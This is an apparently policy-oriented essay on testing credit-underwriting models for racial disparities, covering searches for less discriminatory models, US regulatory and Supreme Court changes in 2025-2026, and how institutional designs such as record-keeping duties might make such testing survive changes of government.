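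A former regulator told Black and colleagues that many lenders already sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. They ban the red ones, investigate the yellow ones, and allow the green ones because of their clear connection to credit. *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting* (2024) goes further, using causal inference to remove the link between unconventional data and protected characteristics while keeping the rest of the data's predictive value. On a public credit dataset, the method improved accuracy across racial groups.

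Outcome tests cannot replace this one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit models that made identical predictions for every applicant, although gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history. Their approval gaps would be the same, but a lender using the model influenced by gender could face a disparate treatment claim.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

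The final test is to look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. According to Black and colleagues, most lenders remove one variable at a time, retrain the model and see whether the gap shrinks. A few lenders train thousands of models and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

Dropping the variables behind a disparity is the usual method, but it seems to work less well than automated searches over many models. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation that worked with two Stanford professors, found that dropping these variables did not produce less discriminatory models and often made predictions much worse, while the searches improved fairness measures.

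These searches can work because training a model involves chance. For example, the computer learns from a randomly chosen part of the data, so two runs of the same program can produce equally accurate models that approve different people. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Within most combinations of data and method, accuracy varied by less than 5%, but the gap between groups often varied by about 20%. The largest exception was one method on mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about 5%.

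Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) searched more systematically in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Their program looks for the linear model with the smallest gap in false negative rates. The model may not refuse more creditworthy applicants overall, or approve more applicants who would default, than the lender's current model does. The program can also prove that no linear model within these limits has a smaller gap on the data than the current model, which would help a lender defend its choice.

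They ran 18 audits on three public datasets and found a better alternative every time, sometimes after relaxing the limits by half a percentage point. In 15 of them, the improvement held up on new data. In one audit the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points, but in another it fell by only 0.1. The audits compared men with women, or people with thin credit files with everyone else, and none compared racial groups.

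The evidence suggests that less discriminatory alternatives are common, but not that every lender can make a large improvement. Hays and colleagues caution that lenders train on far more data, which probably makes repeated runs more alike. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* shows that the size of each group and its rate of repayment also restrict which combinations of accuracy and approval gap are mathematically possible. In the invented example, a perfect model would approve 90% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants, so any model with no gap must make some mistakes.

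### When should the search stop?

Lenders have complained that a duty to search has no obvious end. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value of reducing the gap by one percentage point. The lender can stop when

b × expected reduction from one more model ≤ c

If reducing the gap by one point is worth $10,000 and training a model costs $50, the lender can stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by 0.005 points or less. Their method calculates an upper limit on that expected reduction, which the lender could show to a court. In their experiments, the gains became tiny after about 60 models. Computing time for all 4 million models cost about $165, but a bank would spend far more on staff to check and approve a new model.

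Under the rule, someone must still decide how much a smaller gap is worth. The rule also covers only repeated runs of a chosen training process, so a lender that stopped after 60 models could still have missed a useful new source of data.

The search is harder for outsiders, who rarely have the lender's model or data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training as few as seven small models and using a formula to estimate the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness that a large one could achieve. A rejected applicant would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the lender's model size and the amount of data used to train it. The method is promising for lawsuits, but the paper tests it only on synthetic data.

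### Is model B good enough?

Model B's default rate is 0.1 percentage points higher, and the parties to a dispute could disagree about whether that matters. A lender might call it a 2% relative increase. A plaintiff could reply that, with about 12,000 loans, chance could easily move either rate by 0.2 points.

Comparing the models by profit gives a different result from comparing them by default rate. Model B makes 500 more loans, of which 463 are repaid and 37 default. Gillis and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default. By that rule, the 37 extra defaults cancel the profit on 111 good loans, which leaves B ahead by the profit on 352. A would become the better choice only if a default cost about as much as 12 good loans earn. The lender should also check whether A would do as well with a looser cut-off that brought it to 12,400 loans.

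However, B would fail under the two limits that Gillis and colleagues use by default. Of the 2,500 applicants who would default on a loan, B approves 632 (25.3%), compared with A's 595 (23.8%).

Lenders also disagree about how much performance loss to accept. Some people told Black and colleagues that their firms accepted none, and one complained of modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that a lender may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet reject a less discriminatory model for a smaller loss. Lenders could guard against this inconsistency by setting one tolerance for all model changes before anyone sees the racial results.

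Federal agencies never settled the question either. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) recounts that HUD refused to require alternatives to be "equally effective", while some versions of bank examination procedures used that phrase and others used looser wording. In its cases against the car lenders Honda and Toyota, the CFPB named three alternatives to their markup policies, all of which would have cost the lenders some interest revenue.

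### What each legal view makes of the choice

Under an effects test, model B would be a serious problem for a lender that kept A, particularly a mortgage lender, because under HUD's standard a lender can't justify rejecting an alternative merely because it costs slightly more.

Under a test of intent alone, such as the one in the CFPB's 2026 rule, the lender could keep A. It would not have to explain why it rejected B unless other evidence suggested it wanted to exclude Black applicants.

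If the reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on employment law were applied to credit, adopting B because of the 0.82 would be risky. But under the same opinion, a court can infer intent when an employer refuses an alternative that is equally effective, no more costly and less harmful to one group. Searching for alternatives therefore keeps some legal value even for people who reject liability for gaps. A court can't draw that inference if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, and B's extra defaults would probably make it debatable.

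Under all these views, the lender is safest choosing B because it expects B to be more profitable, if it really does expect that. Choosing B would reduce its exposure under an effects test, and its reason would not depend on race.

### Who could require each test?

The table shows how much support each test would have from five possible grounds.

| Test | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment | Model risk management | Consumer protection | Commercial interest |
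|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome gaps | Strong | Some, as evidence of intent | Little | Some, under state law | Little |
| Accuracy and calibration by group | Some | Little | Strong, but the groups need not be racial | Some, if the lender advertises accuracy | Strong |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | Some | Little | Some | Little | Strong |
| Proxies for race | Some | Strong | Some, if a variable is unreliable | Some | Some |
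| Search for alternatives | Strong | Some, if an alternative costs nothing | Some, for comparing performance | Some, under state law | Some, if an alternative earns more |

Model risk management is the work banks do to prevent faulty models from losing them money. It has nothing to do with civil rights law, so it seems like a good place for these tests, but federal regulators weakened it on April 17, 2026, five days before the CFPB issued its rule. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC, replaced guidance from 2011.

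The new guidance still describes much of what a careful lender would do. Banks should compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes, investigate when the errors exceed limits the bank has set, keep an inventory of models, and have independent experts challenge the models. However, the guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and does not mention comparisons by race. Examiners will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices.

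The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and leaves out generative AI and AI agents. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of these systems. The same bulletin rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on safety and compliance.

A bank can use the guidance to justify checking its model's accuracy for applicants with thin credit files, and this check requires no data on race. If the model is inaccurate for them, better data would help reliable applicants of every race and might also narrow the racial gap. But the bank would not know whether the gap had narrowed, because it would not have measured it.

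Commercial interest may also be a weaker motive than the table suggests. Black and colleagues found that regulators' examinations drove lenders' testing more than private lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviewees came from larger institutions and spoke before some of the recent federal changes, but their accounts are a reason to doubt that lenders will run all five tests for profit alone.

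### Keeping the result apart from the pass mark

A report that says only "model A failed" becomes hard to use when the law changes. If the lender keeps the underlying measurements, a later examiner can apply a different standard to them:

| Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at least 0.80, as in the four-fifths rule | Fails (0.70) | Passes (0.82) |
| Approval gap below five points, as in Colorado's 2023 draft for life insurers | Needs more tests (21 points) | Needs more tests (12 points) |
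| Default rate of at most 5.0% | Passes (5.0%) | Fails (5.1%) |
| Gap in refusals of creditworthy applicants below ten points (invented) | Fails (19.1 points) | Passes (9.3 points) |

Storing the ratios alone would not be enough. A ratio of 0.70 could come from approval rates of 70% for white applicants and 49% for Black applicants, or from rates of 10% and 7%. In the first case, the lender refuses Black applicants 1.7 times as often as white applicants. In the second, it refuses the two groups at almost the same rate, 93% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants.

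To let someone repeat the work, the lender should keep:

- each application as the model received it, with the score, decision, price and any later repayments;
- each version of the model, with its cut-off, training data and dates of use;
- the code for each test, including its settings and the method for estimating race;
- the pass mark, in a separate dated document that names the law or policy behind it and the person who chose it.

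An examiner in 2030 could use these records to run a new test on the models of 2026. The lender would have to keep the records longer than Regulation B's usual 25 months, because many car loans run for several years and the records would otherwise miss late defaults. Some lenders will prefer to delete the records because a plaintiff might demand them.

Race data should be in a separate file with restricted access. Many lenders already keep this data from the people who build models, but Black and colleagues found that this can be too restrictive. Some modellers were told to fix a model without being allowed to see the test results, so they had to guess what was wrong. As a compromise, one institution lets its modellers run an automatic bias check without seeing anyone's race, but limits the number of runs because repeated runs could reveal the hidden data.

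### What neutral wording cannot fix

All five tests need applicants' race or an estimate of it, unless the lender settles for substitute groups such as people with thin credit files. Outside mortgages, lenders usually estimate race with BISG. Black and colleagues argue that regulators' acceptance of BISG gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers their race even where the law would have let them. Lenders have no comparable method for characteristics such as disability, and the firms in the study mostly tested for disparities by race and sex. A government that restricted racial estimates could therefore stop most of this testing without banning any of the five tests.

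Renaming a test does not change why a lender acts on it. Meursault and colleagues found in a 2022 Philadelphia Fed paper that lenders could reduce disparities by using separate cut-offs for poorer neighbourhoods, although they would also approve more people who default. Neighbourhood income is a neutral category, but the Office of Legal Counsel's objection would still apply if a lender's emails showed that it chose the cut-offs to raise approvals of Black applicants.

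The lender's reason for choosing model B also matters. The lender has a good answer to the objection if it compared expected profits first and chose B on that basis, but not if it chose B for its ratio and wrote the profit analysis afterwards. Its saved files would show which came first.

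## Which institutional designs last, and should they?

Lenders can keep full records and plan their tests carefully without a law requiring it, but Black and colleagues' interviews suggest that few would. Legislators who want testing to continue therefore need laws that their successors will leave alone. Political scientists have several theories of why some laws last, but these are based mostly on welfare, tax and labour policy and may fit lending and insurance less well.

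### The years after a law passes

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other areas after Congress passed them. He argues that reforms last when they break up the old alliances around a policy, which leaves opponents without a base of support for reversing them. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he cited research that put a federal programme's chance of ending or changing form at 4% to 5% a year during its first decade, or between 34% and 40% over the ten years. Programmes that survive their first decade are much safer.

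Patashnik also warned that a law is at risk if its benefits are thinly spread while its costs fall heavily on a few groups, if only one party voted for it, or if its costs arrive years before its benefits. Colorado's 2024 AI act had at least two of these problems. Companies knew what they would have to do and by when, but the legislature repealed the act before the people it might have protected received any benefit.

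The effects test in credit is harder to explain this way, because it was 49 years old when the CFPB abolished it. *How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of US state referendums, finds that policies last largely because people stop thinking about them, and finds no evidence that policies build their own support. Regulation B fits this pattern fairly well, because the effects test seems to have been safest when regulators used it least. Bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination appeared in 1995 and 1997, soon after ten agencies had endorsed the test, and the next big attack followed the CFPB's 2013 bulletin on car loans.

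### Policies that create their own supporters

Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, is more optimistic that a policy can help secure its own survival. A policy may give groups money or influence that they then organise to defend. It may also lead people to make commitments that are hard to reverse. Under Social Security, the American public pension, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. A switch to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own. President Reagan could not overcome this problem, but Britain's scheme was less developed, and Margaret Thatcher privatised much of the country's pension provision.

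Fair lending law created some defenders, such as BLDS and SolasAI, which sell the analysis the law encouraged and sued when the CFPB withdrew the effects test. But lenders made few commitments they could not reverse. A bank that stops testing saves money immediately, and nobody has to pay twice. Mortgage data come closer to Pierson's idea, because lenders have already built systems to report them, and researchers, regulators and advocates all use the same fields.

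Policies can also create opponents. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel, who found that the American regulations of the early 1970s covered so many industries that companies with little else in common began to organise together. This helps explain why Colorado's AI act, which covered most of the economy, met more resistance than the state's insurance law. Pierson admits that such examples are easy to find and that nobody knows how common the effects are.

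### Rules that decay without repeal

A law can also lose its effect without any change to its text. Jacob Hacker calls this drift. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines it as a change in a policy's results because nobody updated its rules when the world changed. A minimum wage that does not rise with prices is the usual example. Opponents of a popular policy often prefer drift to repeal, because they only have to block an update and few voters will notice.

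ECOA's privilege for self-tests has drifted. Congress never weakened it, but it now protects less of the testing that matters. It covers a bank that sends people of different races to pose as borrowers, which was a sensible way to check loan officers in 1996. It usually does not cover a statistical test of existing applications, which lenders need now that software makes the decisions.

Agencies openly rewrote their rules in 2025 and 2026, so drift explains little about those changes. Some are closer to what Galvin and Hacker call conversion, putting an existing rule to a new use. The Office of Legal Counsel kept Title VII's wording but read "business necessity" to cover almost any rational practice. The FTC has converted one statute twice, first to attack racial price gaps and then to attack efforts to correct them.

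Galvin and Hacker also expect the losers from drift to look for places where their opponents cannot block them. Supporters of disparate impact did much the same after the federal reversal by turning to attorneys general, state legislatures and courts.

### Procedures that bind later officials

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who publish together as McNollgast, argue that politicians use procedure to protect policies from their successors. *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999) applies this idea to the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules. In 1940, President Roosevelt had vetoed an earlier bill to restrain agencies. After he died in 1945, Democrats expected to lose the presidency, and by then Democratic presidents had appointed many of the judges. Strict procedures enforced by courts now looked to Democrats like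 a good way to "hard wire" the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic regulation.

Such procedures work by making change slow and expensive. An agency must publish a proposal, answer comments and give reasons that a judge will accept. The procedures also let the groups that supported the original law take part in any decision to change it.

The lending record supports the first claim better than the second. A judge suspended HUD's 2020 housing rule because the department had probably failed to justify it, and a new president took office before the case could be resolved. But the CFPB went from proposal to binding rule in 250 days and changed little in response to comments. Procedure is more likely to delay a determined agency than to stop it. It also protects whichever rule is in force, so a future CFPB that wants to restore the effects test will face the same delay.

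### Statutes, enforcers and private suits

The obvious way to make a testing duty last is to put it in a statute. Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, a statute, while the OCC changed its handbook 82 days after the executive order. But a statute also preserves mistakes. If Colorado's legislature had written the Division of Insurance's 2023 draft test into law, insurers might still have to treat a variable as discriminatory whenever its weight changed at all.

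To pass a statute, sponsors also have to make concessions. Patashnik cites evidence that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one that half of each party supported, even if the total number of votes was similar. Sponsors may therefore do better with a weaker law that both parties can accept. Colorado tried another compromise in its insurance law, putting the general duty in the statute and leaving the details to a regulator. The duty has lasted for more than five years, but the regulator has still not finished the test.

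An evaluation regime is safer with several enforcers than with one. When federal agencies stopped pursuing disparate impact, Massachusetts could still reach its settlement with Earnest, although Congress could override all the states. But a lender operating in fourteen states may have to satisfy fourteen regulators who disagree about how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The lender pays for repeated examinations, and the states pay for separate teams of examiners. Agreeing on one data format would reduce these costs without requiring the states to agree on a standard.

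Private suits are harder for a president to stop, because no agency has to approve them. They work poorly when victims cannot see the pattern, and they make it risky for a company to keep its own test results. Somin's complaint that companies abandon reasonable requirements to avoid being accused applies here too. Private suits may therefore discourage some voluntary testing, in addition to creating legal fees. A right to sue also needs to be explicit. After *Alexander v. Sandoval*, people who had relied on an implied right to enforce the Title VI regulations could no longer use it.

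### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress used to protect some regulators by giving them fixed terms and letting the president remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving such a reason. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026).

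Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, so the president must be able to remove its commissioners. The same reasoning probably applies to EEOC commissioners, because the EEOC sues employers.

Another advantage of multi-member commissions was that the minority could explain publicly what was wrong with a decision. Andrew Ferguson did so in 2024, when he attacked the FTC's theory of unfair discrimination as a minority commissioner. Two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the commission proposed its statement on AI accuracy by a vote of 2 to 0.

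The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Governor Lisa Cook keep her seat while she challenges her removal. Roberts stressed the long tradition of central banks that presidents do not control. But officials who are protected from removal may still not support a particular test. That April, for example, the Fed joined two other agencies in weakening the guidance on model risk.

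The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) may leave room for an independent body that only measures. The ruling does not define the limits of executive power, and it contrasts the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore be able to create an office that collects lending records and publishes the results, with leaders the president cannot fire at will. The office would be safest if its formal job were to inform Congress.

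Such an office could not sue a lender that refused to send its records. Another agency would have to sue, and a president could tell that agency not to. Congress would also have to pay for a second staff. Roberts adds that officials whom Congress shields from the president often become more dependent on Congress, and a hostile committee could cut the office's budget. States have more freedom because the ruling concerns federal officers.

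### Public data and private records

Public data let people outside the government repeat an analysis after the government loses interest. They also create users who will notice if a field disappears, which is the kind of support Pierson describes. But public figures can mislead. The 1990 mortgage records showed large gaps in denials but left out the credit histories that explained part of them. Adding more detail makes it easier to identify borrowers, and lenders pay to collect and check the data. An agency can also still remove the most useful fields, as the CFPB did with prices in its small-business rule.

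A duty to keep records attracts less attention and costs less, since lenders already have the files. It lets examiners later test decisions that nobody tested at the time. Regulation B's usual retention period of 25 months is too short for this. Extending it to 60 months would match the time ECOA allows for lawsuits, so lenders could not lawfully discard evidence while a borrower could still sue. Lenders would object that they were storing material for their opponents, and a data breach would expose five years of personal information instead of two.

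If a legislature can pass only one measure, a record-keeping requirement is a good choice, because every other kind of evaluation depends on records. But the records are useless if no one ever gains the power to demand them.

### Standards bodies and companies that sell tests

A president cannot dismiss the members of an outside standards body. One such body, the NAIC, issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin spread widely partly because it was vague. States that disagree about racial gaps could all accept a request to test for "errors" and "bias". Bodies that need their members' agreement often produce vague text. Industry experts may also dominate the work because their employers can pay for their time.

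Relying on outside bodies can delay a law as well as protect it. The European Union postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the European Commission had proposed, mainly because the technical standards were late. A legislature can limit this risk by setting a simple test that applies until the outside body finishes a better one.

Companies that sell testing have a more direct reason to defend it. BLDS and SolasAI could argue in court that the CFPB's rule would cost them business, which is a clearer injury than a borrower's fear of discrimination. In a similar example from Pierson, the American Association of Retired Persons recruited many members by selling them health insurance to cover gaps in public benefits, and became a powerful lobby for the elderly.

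Vendors may lobby for complicated tests because they can charge more for them. Lenders would pay for the tests and might pass the cost on to borrowers. Opponents can also dismiss the regime as serving business interests, and sometimes they will be right. Publishing the method would help, because lenders could then run the test themselves or hire a cheaper vendor.

### Start dates

Giving companies time to prepare for a rule can doom it. Colorado's AI act was originally due to take effect 21 months after the governor signed it, but legislators delayed it further, and opponents used the time to organise. The CFPB narrowed its small-business data rule before any lender had reported, so lenders had no finished reporting system to defend and no researchers were relying on the data. Patashnik makes the same point about President Obama's health care law, whose costs were visible years before some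 of its main benefits arrived.

A sudden start also has drawbacks, because companies make more mistakes, regulators are not ready to answer questions, and small firms may have to buy advice in a hurry. Colorado's insurance law handled this better than the AI act did, because insurers began with inventories and governance while the state worked on a test. A legislature could go further by requiring companies to keep records immediately and publish results after a year, with penalties starting after three. By the time opponents won an election, the regime would have produced something that people used.

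### The social cost of carbon

American governments have fought over a number in climate policy as well as in fair lending. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. If a rule would prevent a million tons of emissions and the estimate is $50, the government counts $50 million in climate benefits.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) recounts its history. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began using such estimates after a federal court ruled on fuel efficiency standards in 2008. The Obama administration set up a working group to produce a common figure, and each later administration changed it:

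| Date | Official approach | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Worldwide damage, discounted at 2.5% a year | $50, for emissions in 2030 |
| 2019 | Damage in the United States only, discounted at 3% or 7% | $8 or $1 |
| 2021 | Worldwide damage, discounted at 2.5% | $89, for emissions in 2030 |
| 2023 | New EPA method, discounted at 2.5% to 1.5% | $140 to $380, for emissions in 2030 |
| 2025 | No common figure | None |

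The amounts are in dollars of different years, but inflation explains only a small part of the changes. Most of the fall in 2019 came from two choices. One was to ignore damage abroad. The other was the discount rate, which determines how much a future loss counts today. For damage of $1,000 a hundred years from now, the present value is:

- at 2%: 1,000 / 1.02¹⁰⁰ = $138
- at 3%: 1,000 / 1.03¹⁰⁰ = $52
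- at 7%: 1,000 / 1.07¹⁰⁰ = $1.15

Climate science cannot settle which discount rate is right, because the answer depends partly on how much people alive now owe to people not yet born. The first Trump administration was therefore able to keep the social cost of carbon calculation and change the inputs until the result hardly mattered. Similarly, the Office of Legal Counsel kept the three steps of the disparate impact test but made the second very easy to pass.

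The second Trump administration went further. An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. On May 5, Jeffrey Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly required. An agency under court order to count tons of emissions could do so but should not convert them into dollars. Clark, who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the dollar figures would mislead the public and were too uncertain, listing among the uncertainties whether human emissions were changing the climate at all.

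Uncertainty is a real problem for an estimate that has ranged from $1 to $380, but leaving the figure out of a calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero, a more extreme value than any in the table. Friedman reported in the *New York Times* that Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped develop the idea, said the change meant that "feelings, not facts" would guide policy. His criticism is fair to the decision to drop climate damage altogether, but less fair to the argument over discount rates, which facts alone can't settle.

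Changes of method also make official analyses hard to compare. The government analysed its greenhouse gas regulations when it issued them in 2024 and again when it rescinded them in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* reports that both analyses found the regulations would produce net economic benefits, but that they used different approaches. The 2026 analysis, for example, left out the health effects of other pollutants.

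Clark's memo did not bind anyone outside the federal government. States had already used the social cost of carbon in their own rules, and they could still use the published estimates. Economists also kept studying the effects the EPA had left out. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* uses a model of the car market to estimate how repealing vehicle standards would affect emissions, manufacturers and drivers up to 2050. It criticises the EPA for counting only the first two and a half years of fuel savings and for ignoring local air pollution.

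The official climate-damage figure did not last, because it rested on executive orders and no statute required it, but the knowledge behind it survived in published models that anyone could run. Lending is different because economists can estimate climate damage without confidential company files, but they cannot calculate a lender's racial gap unless someone has kept the lender's records.

### Should elections change what a government measures?

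The designs above would help a policy survive a change of government, which is not always good. Political entrenchment means making a policy hard for a later majority to change, even if voters want the change. In McNollgast's history, for example, New Deal Democrats tried to limit what a future Republican president could do.

Roberts gives the democratic argument against this in *Slaughter*. If officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters, people know whom to blame and can vote them out. This is persuasive for setting the standard in an evaluation, because whether an unintended racial gap is a wrong is a question of values, and statisticians have no special authority to answer it. A 1982 letter in the AEI Journal on Government and Society similarly argued that experts on safety rules could work out what it would cost to reduce a hazard, but politicians whom voters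 could punish should decide how much to spend.

Either side can also use entrenchment. When Congress disapproved the CFPB's bulletin on car loans, it prevented later directors from issuing a similar one without new legislation. A future Congress could write a test for "woke AI" into a statute, let private citizens sue under it and pay outside companies to run the audits. People who recommend these designs for disparate impact should consider whether they would accept them for that test too.

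But elections are a crude way to choose a metric. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) uses voters' preferences as one benchmark for judging how democratic agencies' rules are. Few people choose a president because of Regulation B, so a new president's victory is weak evidence of what voters want the rule to contain. After losing her case, Slaughter raised another worry, that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power*.

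The best argument for protecting some measurements starts from Roberts's premise. Voters can hold a government responsible for a decision only if they can find out what happened afterwards. Suppose that, among card applicants with similar finances, the gap in approval rates was two percentage points before the CFPB dropped the effects test. If the gap is still two points in 2029, supporters of the change will have evidence that the old rule was unnecessary. If it has grown to five, critics will have evidence that the rule had an effect. If lenders have thrown away the records, neither side will have evidence, and voters won't be able to judge the officials by the results of their decision.

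### Protecting the records but not the standard

One compromise is to make measurement hard to change but leave standards and penalties to ordinary politics. A lender should store its results separately from the pass mark, and this compromise applies the same advice to governments.

| Field | What the law would protect | What a new government could change |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Applications, decisions, prices and applicants' race | Whether an unintended gap is unlawful |
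| Life insurance | Applications, prices and claims | How large a gap an insurer must correct |
| Hiring software | The number of people in each group whom the software scored and selected | Whether there is a minimum ratio |
| Greenhouse gases | Tons of emissions | The discount rate and the price per ton |
| Advanced AI models | Test results and a copy of the model tested | Which result is too dangerous for release |

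The compromise has a good chance of lasting, because people who disagree about the standard can still use the records. McNollgast make a related argument about the 1946 act, that procedures which serve a fair purpose as well as a political one are more likely to survive in court and in later Congresses than procedures that only help one side.

New York City's hiring law comes close to this arrangement, since it requires employers to publish a ratio but sets no minimum. It has survived, but few employers appear to publish their audits. A duty to measure needs its own penalty and someone to enforce it, so measurement and penalties are harder to separate than the table suggests. A government that wanted to end the measuring could keep the law and stop fining companies that ignored it.

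Companies would also resist keeping records that a later government could use against them. Colorado reduced this fear by preventing private plaintiffs from obtaining what insurers send the state, but that also kept the public from seeing it. A legislature could publish totals for each lender and keep individual files confidential for several years. Voters could then judge the totals, though a total alone might be enough to prompt a lawsuit.

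A deeper objection is that choosing what to measure is already political. A government that records applicants' race, but not their religion or hometown, has decided which differences deserve attention. The EEOC made a similar argument when it said its workforce reports might promote discrimination. People who think the government should never classify anyone by race see keeping the data as part of the problem, so to them a compromise that protects the data favors their opponents.

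The objection is correct, but it applies to ending data collection as well as to starting it. A government that deletes the race field also decides which differences people will be able to see. Recording simple facts, such as who applied and what the lender decided, lets people investigate more questions than recording one official ratio does. Someone must still choose which groups to record, and no design can make that choice neutral.

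Legislators could at least make the choice openly by requiring an act of Congress to end an existing data series, while letting each new administration add measures. An administration worried about discrimination against white applicants could use the same records to look for it. Companies would have more to report after each change of power, and opponents of racial classification would have to win a vote in Congress to stop the collection. That is a substantial burden on those opponents, and it is easier to defend if the protection expires after about ten years unless Congress renews it.
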